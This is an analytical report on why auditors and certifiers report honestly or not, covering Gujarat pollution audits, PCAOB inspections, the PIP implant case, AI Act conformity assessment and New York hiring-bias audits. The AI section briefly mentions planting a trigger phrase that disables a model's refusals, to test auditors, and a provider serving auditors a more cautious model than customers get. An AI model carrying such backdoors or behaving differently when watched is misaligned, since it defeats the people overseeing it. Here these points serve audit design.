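The plants under the reformed system responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower than that of the other plants. The reduction was mostly in water pollution and among the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely rose. The gap was partly due to a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the gap shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

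The dirtiest plants had the most to lose from an accurate report, because the board reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. In the year before the experiment, the board cut off utilities at about a tenth of the plants at least once. Honest audits would probably have had less effect if the board had never acted on them.

The researchers introduced the reforms as a bundle, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed, but two comparisons offer clues. Reported pollution rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonuses began. This suggests that the bonuses helped, though reports had been more truthful from the first season, before anyone could earn one. Auditors whose work at a plant under the old system had recently been back-checked also became more accurate at such plants. Neither comparison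 was randomised, so both are weaker evidence than the main results.

The parts probably depend on each other anyway. If a regulator raises auditors' pay but never checks their work, a plant can still pay them on the side for a good report. If it checks their work but lets plants choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency will still attract clients. And if it assigns auditors but leaves the fee at 24,000 rupees, the auditors can't afford to take the measurements. Even with the higher pay, the average payment rose by only 21,000 rupees, while the researchers estimate that doing the work properly cost an auditor about 26,000 more than not doing it.

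3ie, a non-profit that supported the study, reports that the board changed its rules in January 2015 so that auditors would be randomly assigned and have their work double-checked. It doesn't mention central payment or accuracy bonuses, so the permanent system may be weaker than the one tested in the experiment. The tested reform also made no clear difference to how many plants avoided an audit altogether. Around three in ten plants in the experiment filed no report in a given year.

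### Inspecting the auditors of American companies

The United States still lets companies choose and pay their auditors, but it puts the auditors under public supervision. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit body that decides who may audit listed companies, inspects their work and fines them for violations. In the inequality, this supervision raises the chance of detection and the penalty but does not change the fees at risk.

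PCAOB inspectors select audits partly by risk and partly at random, and the audit firm has no say in the choice, according to the PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025). They read the auditor's working papers and interview the team. The most serious findings go into Part I.A of the inspection report, which lists audits where the firm signed its opinion without enough appropriate evidence. The inspectors assess whether the auditor did enough work to justify its conclusion. Unlike the back-checkers in Gujarat, they don't repeat the audit to find out whether the conclusion was true. In its report on Deloitte, the PCAOB (2026) notes that a deficiency does not necessarily mean that the company's accounts are materially misstated.

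The audit deficiency rate for all inspected firms rose from 29% in 2020 to 46% in 2023, according to Thomson Reuters' *Audit deficiency rate drops in 2024 in sign of improvement* (2025). Jha's *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (2026) reports that the rate then fell to 38% in 2024 and 23% in 2025. The 2025 inspections covered parts of 780 audits by 143 firms.

| Type of audit firm | How often the PCAOB inspects it | Deficient audits, 2024 | Deficient audits, 2025 |
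|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four US firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG, PwC) | Every year | 20% | 8% |
| All six US firms in global networks, including the Big Four | Every year | 26% | 13% |
| Other US firms with more than 100 listed clients | Every year | 52% | 18% |
| Other US firms with 100 or fewer | At least every three years | 53% | 32% |
| Foreign firms in global networks | Usually every three years | 24% | 26% |
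| Other foreign firms | Usually every three years | 76% | 58% |

Size, training and the support of a network could explain much of the pattern, so the 2025 column doesn't establish that frequent inspection makes auditors careful. In 2024, US firms outside the global networks did almost equally badly whether inspectors came every year or every three years. Foreign firms in the networks did much better than either group that year despite infrequent inspections. All of these firms face inspection, so there is no comparison group like the 240 Gujarat plants under the old system.

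The sharp fall at the Big Four is also hard to interpret. EY's rate dropped from 37% in 2023 to 28% in 2024 and 5% in 2025 (Ho and Flook, 2026, *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*). EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and talent. PCAOB staff had credited the larger firms' earlier improvement to more in-person work, better training and closer supervision.

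George Kramer, who spent 12 years in the PCAOB's legal office, suspects that the inspectors' findings may have become softer. In *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), Kramer calculates that the earlier trend would have led to a Big Four rate of 14% to 17%, not 8%. Meanwhile, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. Audit firms can ask the board to change a draft report, then ask the SEC to review the findings. Kramer thinks the board or the SEC may have removed findings, but admits that this is speculation about a confidential process.

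Other evidence is mixed. Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025) reports that the acting chair was already certain in 2025, before the new chair took office, that deficiency rates would fall again, which makes it less likely that the new board produced the whole improvement. Rates also fell steeply at smaller US firms, which have less political influence than the Big Four, while the rate at foreign network firms rose slightly. Protecting only the largest firms would not explain this pattern, though more lenient inspections in general could explain some of it.

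The threat of punishment has weakened. Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board PCAOB Enforcement Activity* (2026) counts 28 completed enforcement actions over auditing in 2025 before the previous chair left in July, and five in the rest of the year. Over 98% of the year's $17.6 million in penalties came under the previous chair. Some slowdown is normal when leadership changes. But if it lasts, auditors will risk less punishment for going easy on a client, while having as much to lose from an honest fail as before.

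Deficiency rates can't show whether American audits have improved, because they fall both when auditors do better work and when inspectors look less closely. The Center for Audit Quality, an industry body, warns in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* that results may not be comparable from year to year. In a later update, the Center for Audit Quality (2026) reports only one restatement of accounts connected with the 312 audits inspected at the six largest firms. That is somewhat reassuring, but companies usually restate their accounts only after someone has found the error.

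The new board also plans to inspect each firm's overall system of quality control instead of deficiencies in particular audits, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*. This could catch a problem that affects hundreds of audits at once. But Michael Power's *The Audit Society* criticised this kind of shift from examining an activity to examining the controls over it. A firm can have impressive procedures for supervising audits and still approve bad accounts, and inspectors will struggle to notice that if they stop opening individual files.

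### From smoke to AI models

Back-checks in Gujarat were straightforward because a college could return to the same chimney ten days later, use the auditor's method and compare the result with the legal limit. Some claims about AI systems can be checked in a similar way. If a provider claims that its model refuses 98% of a fixed set of requests for malicious software, a second assessor can put the same requests to the same version of the model, repeating them because the answers vary.

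Regulators often want to know something broader, such as whether the risk of someone using the model to build a weapon is acceptably low. That risk has no agreed unit and no set limit like 150 milligrams per cubic metre, so two honest assessors could choose different tests or interpret the same results differently. If an auditor passes the model and a second assessor fails it, the regulator can't easily tell whether the auditor was biased or just disagreed.

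This lowers the chance of detection even if the regulator checks as often as in Gujarat. Suppose it re-examines 20% of audits. For a measurable claim, the second assessor might expose nine out of ten false passes, so the overall chance of detection is 18%. For a claim that depends on judgement, it might prove only one in ten, or 2% overall. With the invented penalty of $500,000, the expected cost of a false pass is $90,000 for the measurable claim and $10,000 for the one that depends on judgement. An auditor with $20,000 in fees at risk would therefore be honest about the measurable claim but not about the judgement-based one.

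For AI, the most important reforms are therefore those that reduce the fees an auditor could lose by being strict. A public authority can assign an auditor and pay it from a common fund without knowing how dangerous the model is. This also helps reduce unconscious bias, which is likely to be worse where auditors have to rely on judgement. A later section covers whether the new AI laws take this approach.

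Assigning auditors to AI providers would be harder to organise than it was in Gujarat, where 42 audit firms took part in the first year and 34 in the second. Those firms measured standard pollutants by standard methods, so one could replace another. If only three organisations can test the most advanced models, each will expect to audit the same providers again and may hope to sell them other services. American law restricts the other services that financial auditors can sell to the companies they audit, and a similar rule for AI auditors would make assignment more effective.

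Setting the fee is also harder for an AI audit than it was in Gujarat, where the researchers could calculate the cost of a set of samples and laboratory tests. It is much less clear when the auditor of an AI system has done enough, so a fixed fee rewards stopping early. The authority could specify a minimum amount of testing and pay separately for further work when the first results look worrying. That would give auditors a reason to find problems worth investigating, and a second assessor could check whether their requests for more money were justified.

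Accuracy bonuses transfer badly to AI audits. In Gujarat, an auditor earned more by agreeing with a second measurement of the same smoke. If an AI auditor earned more by agreeing with a second opinion, the auditor would have a reason to guess what the other assessor would think. An auditor who found an unfamiliar danger could lose money for reporting it if the other assessor had missed it.

For AI, planted faults may test auditors better than back-checks do. Duflo and colleagues mention a 2012 theoretical proposal by Rahman, in which the person who hires a monitor secretly changes something at random and sees whether the monitor reports it. They consider back-checks a good substitute for pollution audits. With AI, an authority could arrange for some of the models sent to auditors to contain a hidden flaw, such as a phrase that switches off the model's refusals. The authority would then know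 that the auditor should report that flaw, without having to agree with anyone on how to measure safety in general. The provider would have to help and keep the secret from the auditor. Auditors might also become good at finding planted flaws and remain poor at finding natural ones. But an auditor that repeatedly missed planted flaws would have trouble defending its other reports.

Inspections like the PCAOB's could work too, because an inspector can see that an auditor's evidence doesn't support its conclusion without knowing the true risk. Such inspections need a standard for how much evidence is enough, which financial auditors have and AI auditors mostly lack. Until there is one, an inspector could at least check that the auditor ran the tests it described and reported any unfavorable results.

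Unannounced checks also help. Auditors in Gujarat arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could switch on its pollution controls for the day. An AI provider could likewise give the auditor a more cautious version of the model than its customers get. The auditor, or someone checking the auditor's work, can open an ordinary customer account without notice and compare the answers. This would not show what a provider does with models it hasn't released.

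The regulator still has to act on the result. The Gujarat board could compare a reading with a legal limit and order a plant to close, but a regulator who learns that an auditor has "serious doubts" about a model's safeguards must decide how serious they are, and the provider will dispute them. The regulator could limit such disputes by announcing in advance what will happen if a model fails particular repeatable tests, even though those tests cover only part of the danger.

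## Does making intermediaries liable make them check?

The Gujarat experiment improved audits by changing who chose and paid the auditors. Lawmakers often try the simpler approach of making the intermediary pay when the firm it represents or certifies causes harm. A certifier that may have to compensate an injured patient has a reason to inspect the factory more closely. But that reason is weak if the certifier could never afford the compensation, and liability can't make its checks useful if it has no way of finding the fault.

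### TÜV Rheinland at the implant factory

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, made silicone breast implants. EU law let manufacturers choose their own certifier, called a notified body, and PIP appointed TÜV Rheinland, a large German one. TÜV's job was to assess PIP's quality system, the procedures meant to ensure that every implant matched the approved design. In 2010 the French authorities established that PIP had been using industrial silicone that did not meet quality standards. Many thousands of women had received the implants. One German health insurer, AOK Bayern, spent €50,000 removing them from 27 patients. PIP became insolvent, so patients turned to TÜV for compensation.

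The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017), known as the Schmitt ruling, records that TÜV visited PIP's premises eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. In that time, TÜV never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants inspected.

Elisabeth Schmitt, who received PIP implants in Germany in December 2008 and had them removed in 2012, argued that delivery notes and invoices would have revealed that PIP was using unapproved silicone. This is plausible, because a manufacturer's purchases of approved silicone should roughly match its implant sales. An announced visit is a much weaker test, since a dishonest manufacturer has time to hide evidence.

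TÜV could have checked what PIP was doing. Under the 1993 directive on medical devices, PIP had to allow all necessary inspections and hand over all relevant information. TÜV could arrive unannounced, carry out tests and suspend or withdraw PIP's certificate if PIP broke the rules. The directive also required TÜV to have experienced scientific staff. Liability is most likely to help in a case like this, where the intermediary is able to check but doesn't.

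### The duty to act on evidence

Schmitt claimed €40,000 from TÜV for non-material damage and lost in two German courts. The appeal court held that certification served only to meet the conditions for selling a device, not to protect patients. It also held that including patients in the contract between PIP and TÜV would extend TÜV's liability indefinitely, and that TÜV's announced visits were sufficient as long as nothing pointed to improper production. Schmitt appealed again, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU court in Luxembourg what the directive required of a certifier.

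The Luxembourg court found that certifiers have no general duty to make surprise inspections, examine devices or read business records. But it held that a certifier has a "duty to be alert", and if it has evidence that a device may not comply, it must take all the steps necessary to establish whether the manufacturer can keep its certificate.

This gives a certifier little reason to look for evidence. The invoices might have exposed PIP, but TÜV had to read them only if something else had already made it suspicious. The AI Act's resignation duty for representatives has the same weakness. The court had a good argument for leaving certifiers some discretion. They must meet strict requirements of independence and expertise, and it makes sense to let experts decide where to look. Occasional surprise visits would have preserved most of that discretion while making it harder for a manufacturer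 to prepare for inspections.

The European Commission had already recommended unannounced audits after the scandal. Informa Pharma Intelligence's *EU Court Ruling Throws Confusion On Need For Notified Body Unannounced Inspections* reported that the judgment left certifiers unsure whether they still had to carry them out. Seven weeks after the judgment, the EU adopted the Medical Devices Regulation, which made such audits compulsory for the future.

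The court also disagreed with the German appeal court about the purpose of certification. It said certification was meant to protect the people who end up with the device, but it did not conclude that those people could sue. The directive did not address certifiers' liability to patients, so national law decides when a careless certifier has to pay. National courts may not treat such claims less favourably than similar domestic ones or make them practically impossible to win. Ireland had asked the court to limit the ruling's effect on past cases if it found that certifiers had "direct and unrestricted liability".

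Courts in France and Germany had already disagreed about whether TÜV was liable for its work for PIP. According to the National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*, written before the Schmitt ruling, the commercial court in Toulon held TÜV liable to French victims in 2013, whether or not PIP had systematically deceived it. Every German court that had dealt with the implants had found TÜV not liable. Toulon was a court of first instance, and courts in both countries decided further PIP cases after 2017, so this contrast doesn't describe the law today.

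The split explains why the PIP case provides little evidence on whether liability makes certifiers check. When TÜV's inspectors were planning a visit in 2005, nobody could have known whether TÜV would owe anything to a patient in France or Germany. A ruling that first establishes a certifier's liability after a scandal can compensate the victims, but it gave the certifier no reason to check the invoices eight years earlier.

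### Firms with too little to lose

Even a clear rule may not make an intermediary check if it couldn't pay the penalty. Suppose a check costs €50,000 and removes a 1% chance of a €15 million penalty. For a firm that could pay the full penalty, the check saves €150,000 on average, so it is worth doing. A firm with only €1 million in assets can't lose more than that, so the check saves it only €10,000 on average, and skipping it is cheaper. The economist Steven Shavell calls this the judgment-proof problem, because a court judgment can't take money that the firm doesn't have.

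| What the firm can lose | Average saving from the check | Is it worth €50,000? |
|---|---|---|
| €15 million or more | €150,000 | Yes |
| €5 million | €50,000 | It breaks even |
| €1 million | €10,000 | No |

Legal limits on fines can have the same effect as a lack of assets. The AI Act sets a maximum fine of €60,000 for a firm that acts as a representative and has a turnover of €2 million. If the chance of receiving that fine is 1%, the expected fine is only €600.

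The problem gets worse when a small firm serves many clients. If the firm with €1 million has 100 clients, each with an independent 1% chance of causing a ruinous claim, there is about a 63% chance that at least one will. Checking a single client then saves the firm only about €3,700 on average, because another client would probably bankrupt it anyway. Representatives that charge low fees need many clients to make a profit, so they are more likely than others to have this weak incentive to check.

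The calculation assumes that the firm's owners care only about money. A conscientious lawyer may check a client's documents without the threat of liability, and a well-known certifier also has its reputation to protect. TÜV was a large company, so a lack of assets wasn't the obvious problem there. But a law that relies on liability is meant for firms that wouldn't check otherwise, and many firms that sell representation are small.

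### Capital and bonds

The simplest remedy is to require intermediaries to have enough capital. In the example, the check is worth its cost only if the firm has at least €5 million to lose. The rule also has to keep that money in the firm that does the work. Otherwise the owners could pay it out to themselves, or a large group could give the risky work to a subsidiary with €1 million.

A bond is harder to evade because the intermediary deposits the money before it starts work and forfeits some or all of it if it fails in its duties. The authority wouldn't have to pursue anyone abroad for payment, as the Italian data protection authority has had to do with Clearview. But the authority would still have to prove the failure, and a firm about to lose €5 million would fight the decision.

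Both remedies are expensive. If tying up €5 million costs a firm 8% a year, the firm needs an extra €400,000 a year in fees, which is what about 850 clients would pay for Prighter's cheapest subscription. With that many clients, €5 million is too little to cover the risk, so the required sum would have to rise with the number of clients and the danger of their products. Some capable small firms would leave the market, and the providers they served would have to pay more or go without a representative.

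### Insurance

Compulsory insurance costs the intermediary less than setting aside the whole sum, because it only has to pay a premium. It also makes victims more likely to get their money. Its effect on checking depends on whether the insurer can tell careful firms from careless ones.

Suppose the insurer covers the whole €15 million. If it can verify whether a firm carries out the €50,000 check, it can charge almost nothing for this risk to a firm that does and €150,000 to one that doesn't. Checking then saves the firm about €100,000, even if it has few assets of its own. If the insurer can't tell which firms check, it charges them all the same premium, and a firm saves €50,000 by skipping the check. Insurance has then removed even the €10,000 incentive the firm had when its own €1 million was at stake.

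Insurers usually leave part of each loss with the customer to prevent this. But if the firm has to pay the first €500,000 of any claim, the check saves it only €5,000 on average. To do better, the insurer would need to inspect the firm's work, and might need the provider's test results to judge it. The insurer would then face the same problems of access and competence as the firm.

Insurers would also find AI risk hard to price. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from millions of earlier accidents, but it has no comparable record of harm from a new kind of AI system. One fault in a popular model could also lead to claims against many policyholders at once. Insurers might respond by charging everyone a high premium, or by excluding the largest losses, which are the ones that make insurance necessary.

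The 1993 directive required certifiers to have liability insurance unless the state took on the liability or did the inspections itself. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in Schmitt that this requirement alone did not give patients a right to compensation. Liability insurance covers only what the certifier owes, so the insurer pays a patient nothing if national law does not make the certifier liable to that patient. Lawmakers who want insurance to protect the public therefore have to specify who can claim and for what.

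### Joint liability and indemnities

A law can also make the intermediary jointly liable with the provider, as EU law already does with some representatives of foreign medical device manufacturers. Intermediaries will then try to pass the risk back to the provider through an indemnity. If the provider is rich and reliable, the indemnity largely removes the intermediary's reason to check. This may not matter much, because the provider then bears the loss and is usually the one who can fix the fault. If the provider can't or won't pay, the intermediary keeps the risk, so a careful intermediary would look closely at such providers. But an intermediary with €1 million would still have only €1 million to lose, so joint liability works much better with a capital requirement.

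A law could forbid indemnities for the intermediary's own carelessness and allow them for faults it couldn't have found. That would still give the intermediary some reason to check, without making it bear all of its client's risks.

### Smaller penalties for skipped checks

Compensation depends on harm, which may be rare or take years to appear. A regulator can instead penalise the intermediary for failing to do its own job, whether or not anyone has been hurt. If a firm that skips the €50,000 check has a 30% chance of being caught and fined €200,000, skipping it costs €60,000 on average, which is more than the check itself. Even the firm with €1 million can pay that fine, so the threat is credible.

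This approach needs more inspections, such as the back-checks in Gujarat, and a clear list of what the intermediary must do. Under such a rule, a regulator could have fined TÜV for never looking at PIP's invoices in ten years, and could have discovered this from TÜV's own files in 2005. But intermediaries may do only what is on the list. For example, an invoice check would not catch a manufacturer that bought approved silicone and then resold it.

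Authorities can also take away an intermediary's right to work. This penalty doesn't depend on how much money the firm has, although it won't much deter a firm that is about to close. Professionals who have to sign a report in their own name could likewise be barred from signing another. An engineer who could lose a career may insist on a test that the firm's managers would prefer to skip.

Liability can also make reports less useful. An assessor who might have to pay for a mistaken opinion has a reason to hedge it, and a regulator who reads that the assessor "found no indication" of a serious problem may not learn whether anyone looked for one. Penalties for skipped checks encourage less hedging than liability for wrong conclusions. The regulator can require the assessor to list the tests it ran, the results and anything the provider refused to show, and penalize only false statements in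 that list. The assessor can then give a frank opinion about an uncertain risk without being liable if it turns out to be wrong.

### Where the AI Act relies on certifiers

The AI Act requires a conformity assessment only for high-risk systems, and often lets the provider carry it out. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) maps the procedures. The table combines its findings with the European Union's amendments of July 2026.

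| System | Who assesses it before it goes on sale |
|---|---|
| Biometric systems, such as emotion recognition | A notified body, unless the provider fully applies harmonised standards or common specifications and chooses to assess itself |
| Systems in the other seven sensitive areas, such as recruitment and education | The provider |
| AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts | Whoever the product's own law requires, often a notified body |
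| AI in machinery | Machinery law decides, with new AI requirements due by August 2028 |
| General-purpose AI models | Nobody, because the Act requires no conformity assessment of the model itself |

Certifiers may become less important for biometric systems. Most of the technical standards are still in development, so providers can't yet apply them in full and would need a certifier, known as a notified body. Once the standards are available, a provider that follows them can assess its own system. Manufacturers of some products can also avoid a certifier by following standards, and the July amendments confirm that putting high-risk AI in a product doesn't by itself remove this option.

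Jacobs and colleagues also found a gap for medical devices made for a single patient. Device law exempts most of them from outside assessment, even when they are risky. Since AI in a product counts as high-risk only if the product needs an outside assessment, the exemption removes the AI Act's other requirements for high-risk systems. Custom software that helps a doctor make a life-or-death decision could therefore be exempt from both the assessment and those requirements. The four authors work for Germany's accreditation body, which has an interest in outside assessment, but the gap follows from the wording of the two laws.

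Their second criticism is closer to the PIP case. They argue that one inspection can't establish whether an AI system is safe if its behaviour changes or is hard to predict, so the certifier should keep examining both the system and the organisation behind it while the system is in use. The original Act sometimes allowed a certifier to assess an AI product without assessing the provider's quality system. The Commission's proposed amendment would have fixed this but let some certifiers assess the quality system without testing the AI, which would have been much like TÜV's work at PIP.

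The final amendments avoid both problems, at least on paper. Certifiers of AI in products must assess the quality system and keep it under surveillance, and the rules on examining technical documentation and running tests also apply. Providers who assess themselves have no equivalent outside surveillance, so a recruitment program's quality system may get no outside scrutiny after launch until an authority decides to examine it.

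The amendments also change who selects the certifier for a small group of systems. If a company builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model, or the system is part of a very large online platform, the AI Office is generally responsible for any outside assessment that the Act requires. The Commission assigns the work to a notified body and can take it away immediately if the work is poor. The provider still pays the body directly but no longer decides whether to hire it again. The body therefore has less to gain from pleasing the provider, and the Commission can punish poor work without proving that it harmed anyone.

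### How many certifiers are ready

The number of notified bodies designated under the AI Act was probably still at or near zero in December 2026. After the EU agreed the amendments, Team-NB, the European association of medical device certifiers, wrote that designation could begin only once the necessary EU and national rules were in place, perhaps in early 2027. In June 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the Act, found that it was clear which national authorities were responsible in only nine of the 27 member states, partly clear in 12 and unclear in six. Germany's law took effect on 29 July, according to the Bundesnetzagentur (2026), the network regulator that became the country's main market surveillance authority for AI.

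Some certifiers can assess AI even if the count is low. The amendments let those already approved under certain product laws, such as the device rules, assess AI in the products those laws cover if authorities have checked them against some of the AI Act's requirements for notified bodies. These certifiers must apply for designation under the Act by 28 January 2028. The duties for AI in products start on 2 August that year, so authorities will have about six months to process the last applications.

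Designation should also show more about what each certifier is competent to do. The amendments introduce separate codes for different technologies, including image processing, generative AI and agents, so a certifier that can assess a program for reading scans won't automatically be allowed to assess a chatbot that gives medical advice.

The shortage of certifiers makes strict liability for them a risky policy for now. Taylor (2025) reported in *Euro Roundup* that Team-NB had already warned that a lack of organisations able to review AI devices could hinder the Act. Team-NB represents firms that want easier designation, so it has a reason to emphasise the shortage. But if only a handful of certifiers can assess generative AI and two of them leave because they can't get insurance, manufacturers will wait longer and authorities will be under pressure to approve weaker replacements.

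### Liability without access

The earlier example assumed that the check catches every fault. An intermediary that sees only the provider's paperwork might catch one fault in 20, so the same €50,000 check would prevent only €7,500 of the expected €150,000 loss. Even a firm with €15 million to lose would be better off skipping the check. Capital and bonds don't solve this, because they give the firm a reason to find the fault, but it can't reliably find it from paperwork alone.

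A wealthy intermediary could still demand more access before it accepts the client. It needs to charge about €50,000 for the check if it can examine the system properly, but about €150,000 to cover the risk if it can't. The provider could therefore save about €100,000 by opening its records.

This works only if the provider can't find a cheaper intermediary that doesn't ask for access. A firm with €1 million in assets has an expected loss of only €10,000, so it can underbid a wealthy competitor without checking anything. Liability without a capital requirement could therefore drive business towards the firms least able to pay. A capital requirement would make every bidder charge for the risk or insist on access.

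Saving money by sharing test records would matter to a small manufacturer but hardly to a frontier developer, which could pay an extra €100,000 to keep its records private. For frontier developers, the law would have to give the intermediary a right to see the records and hold it liable for not reading them.

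## What have algorithm audits and compliance vendors found, and missed?

In Gujarat, researchers checked auditors' readings by sending someone else to measure the same chimneys, and learned that the auditors were filing false ones. Algorithm audits rarely get such a direct check. But researchers and officials have reexamined hiring audits in New York and platform audits in Europe, and a former customer of a security compliance company has publicly disputed the company's work. In these cases, we can compare what the intermediary reported with what a later, independent look found.

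A report can pass that test and still mislead. Suppose an auditor examines a program that ranks job applicants. The auditor may correctly calculate that men and women get through at similar rates, but that question is too narrow to reveal that the program rejects nearly everyone over 50. If the auditor declares the program fair after reading only the vendor's policies, the auditor has answered a broad question without access to the program. Reporting a calculation that was never made is giving a false answer. An honest auditor can also give a false answer if the client has invented the data.

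### What New York's bias audit computes

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, was the first law to require independent bias audits of commercial hiring software. An employer that uses such software to screen candidates must hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the software. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

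The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that assesses 100 men and 100 women and advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The impact ratio for women, which is their selection rate divided by the men's, is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that American regulators use, a ratio below 0.8 suggests that a hiring method may be discriminating and deserves a closer look. If the tool had advanced 39 women, the ratio would have fallen below that threshold, to 0.78.

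For a tool that scores candidates, the auditor calculates what share of each group scored above the median. Employers often use a much higher cutoff. An employer that interviews only the top tenth of candidates could publish a ratio of 1 for both sexes even if nearly everyone it interviews is a man.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.4 complies by publishing that figure and can keep using the tool. The audit also leaves out age and disability, so a tool with accurate published ratios could still discriminate on those grounds. The city expected publication to help applicants avoid biased tools and give employers a reason to choose fairer ones.

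### Audits that never appeared

Publishing audits works only if applicants can find them. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers with openings in New York, 14 (about 5%) had published a report.

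The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. It covers a tool only if the tool "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Employers decide whether theirs does, so two employers using the same software can reach opposite conclusions. Of the 26 employers that answered follow-up questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this problem, in which an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, considers its tool exempt or is hiding a bad result.

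Some employers probably withheld audits that showed low impact ratios. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, yet people in the audit industry said that many, if not most, tools on the market fall below that level. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it, so applicants never saw the results, though the auditor may have reported them truthfully. A lawyer might well advise against publishing, because a rejected applicant could use a low ratio in a discrimination suit that costs far more than the city's fine.

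The remarks about hidden audits come from *Auditing Work* (Groves and colleagues, 2024), which reports interviews with 16 experts and practitioners. The interviews also show that auditors had little control over their evidence. The law puts the duty on employers, but most employers rent their tools from vendors, who hold much of the data. Some vendors worried about exposing proprietary systems, and confidentiality agreements kept data from some auditors. One client had no record of its applicants' sex, so it assumed that half were women because about half of Americans are. A ratio calculated from that assumption would be false even if the arithmetic was correct. The city also gave little guidance on which records to use, and one auditor said that somebody acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results".

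The interviewees also disagreed about independence. Many had audited companies they already worked with, and some early audits came from another department of the same employer. One auditor argued for working closely with clients because they needed help organising their data before anyone could audit it properly. This is reasonable, since an audit depends on having records to examine, but an auditor who helped design those records will find it harder to report that they are inadequate.

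### Applicants missing from the calculation

Gerchick and colleagues collected audits over a longer period, from July 2023 to early November 2024, and found 116 in 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This figure can't be compared directly with nine ratios out of 386, because an audit can contain dozens of ratios and a single low one puts it in the 53%. Some auditors did calculate unfavourable figures, though, and some employers published them.

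Missing data was a larger problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants, and in several, of most applicants. Auditors disclose the number of these applicants and leave them out of the ratio, as the law allows. Suppose 50 people of unknown sex also applied in the earlier example. The table shows how much leaving them out can matter, using the researchers' method, which keeps the men's selection rate at 50%.

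| Assumption about the 50 | Women selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in a published audit | 40 of 100 | 40% | 0.80 |
| All women, all selected | 90 of 150 | 60% | 1.20 |
| All women, none selected | 40 of 150 | 27% | 0.53 |
| Half of them women, none of those selected | 40 of 125 | 32% | 0.64 |

If everyone of unknown background belonged to the group in question and the tool rejected them all, 70% of the published ratios could have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues accept that this harshest assumption is unlikely. If the applicants of unknown background had the same mix of backgrounds as the rest, the share would fall to 28%. Neither percentage is an estimate of how many tools discriminate, but they show that a published ratio comfortably above 0.8 often doesn't rule out discrimination.

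Some audits had hardly any connection to real applicants. The law allows test data when there isn't enough real data, and 16% of the reports used it. At least one auditor produced the candidates' scores with a random number generator, so the audit didn't measure how the tool would have scored them. Auditors may also pool data from several employers. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all posted audits of tools from the vendor HireVue that seem to include results of the same analyses. Pooling could explain this, but a reader can't tell from a pooled report how the tool treated JetBlue's own applicants.

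Employers and vendors then based broad claims on these narrow results. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the public version of that audit didn't give the number of applicants in each group.

### The Comptroller checks the city

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, could have caught some of these problems. It reviewed published audits from 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems, DLA Piper reports. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, these potential problems concerned the audits' quality, data and methods, the auditors' independence and how employers posted the results.

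The 17 problems are only potential violations, and a full investigation might clear some of the companies. But differences in judgement are unlikely to explain such a large gap, especially as the department had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

The department had also picked an easy group to check. The 32 companies came from lists of published audits compiled at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, so the review left out every employer that had published nothing. The department relied on complaints to find those employers, and few people complained. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline, 75% never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer.

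The department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised stronger reviews of bias audits and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. It refused to investigate why it received so few complaints or to look for violations beyond those complaints, citing limited resources and a lack of evidence of widespread non-compliance. But the law lets employers exempt themselves, so such evidence is unlikely to emerge unless somebody looks for it. Timko and Schmidt expect stricter enforcement, which would benefit their firm, DCI Consulting, because it sells these audits.

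The Comptroller's staff interviewed officials, read documents and tested the helpline, but they didn't rerun any hiring tool on its applicants. An employer whose paperwork was in order but whose ratio was made up could therefore have passed both their review and the city's.

### A much broader question for platforms

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the entire platform obeys the law, including its obligations to handle complaints, protect children and reduce "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content. The auditor must then give an opinion that is positive, positive with comments or negative, according to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*.

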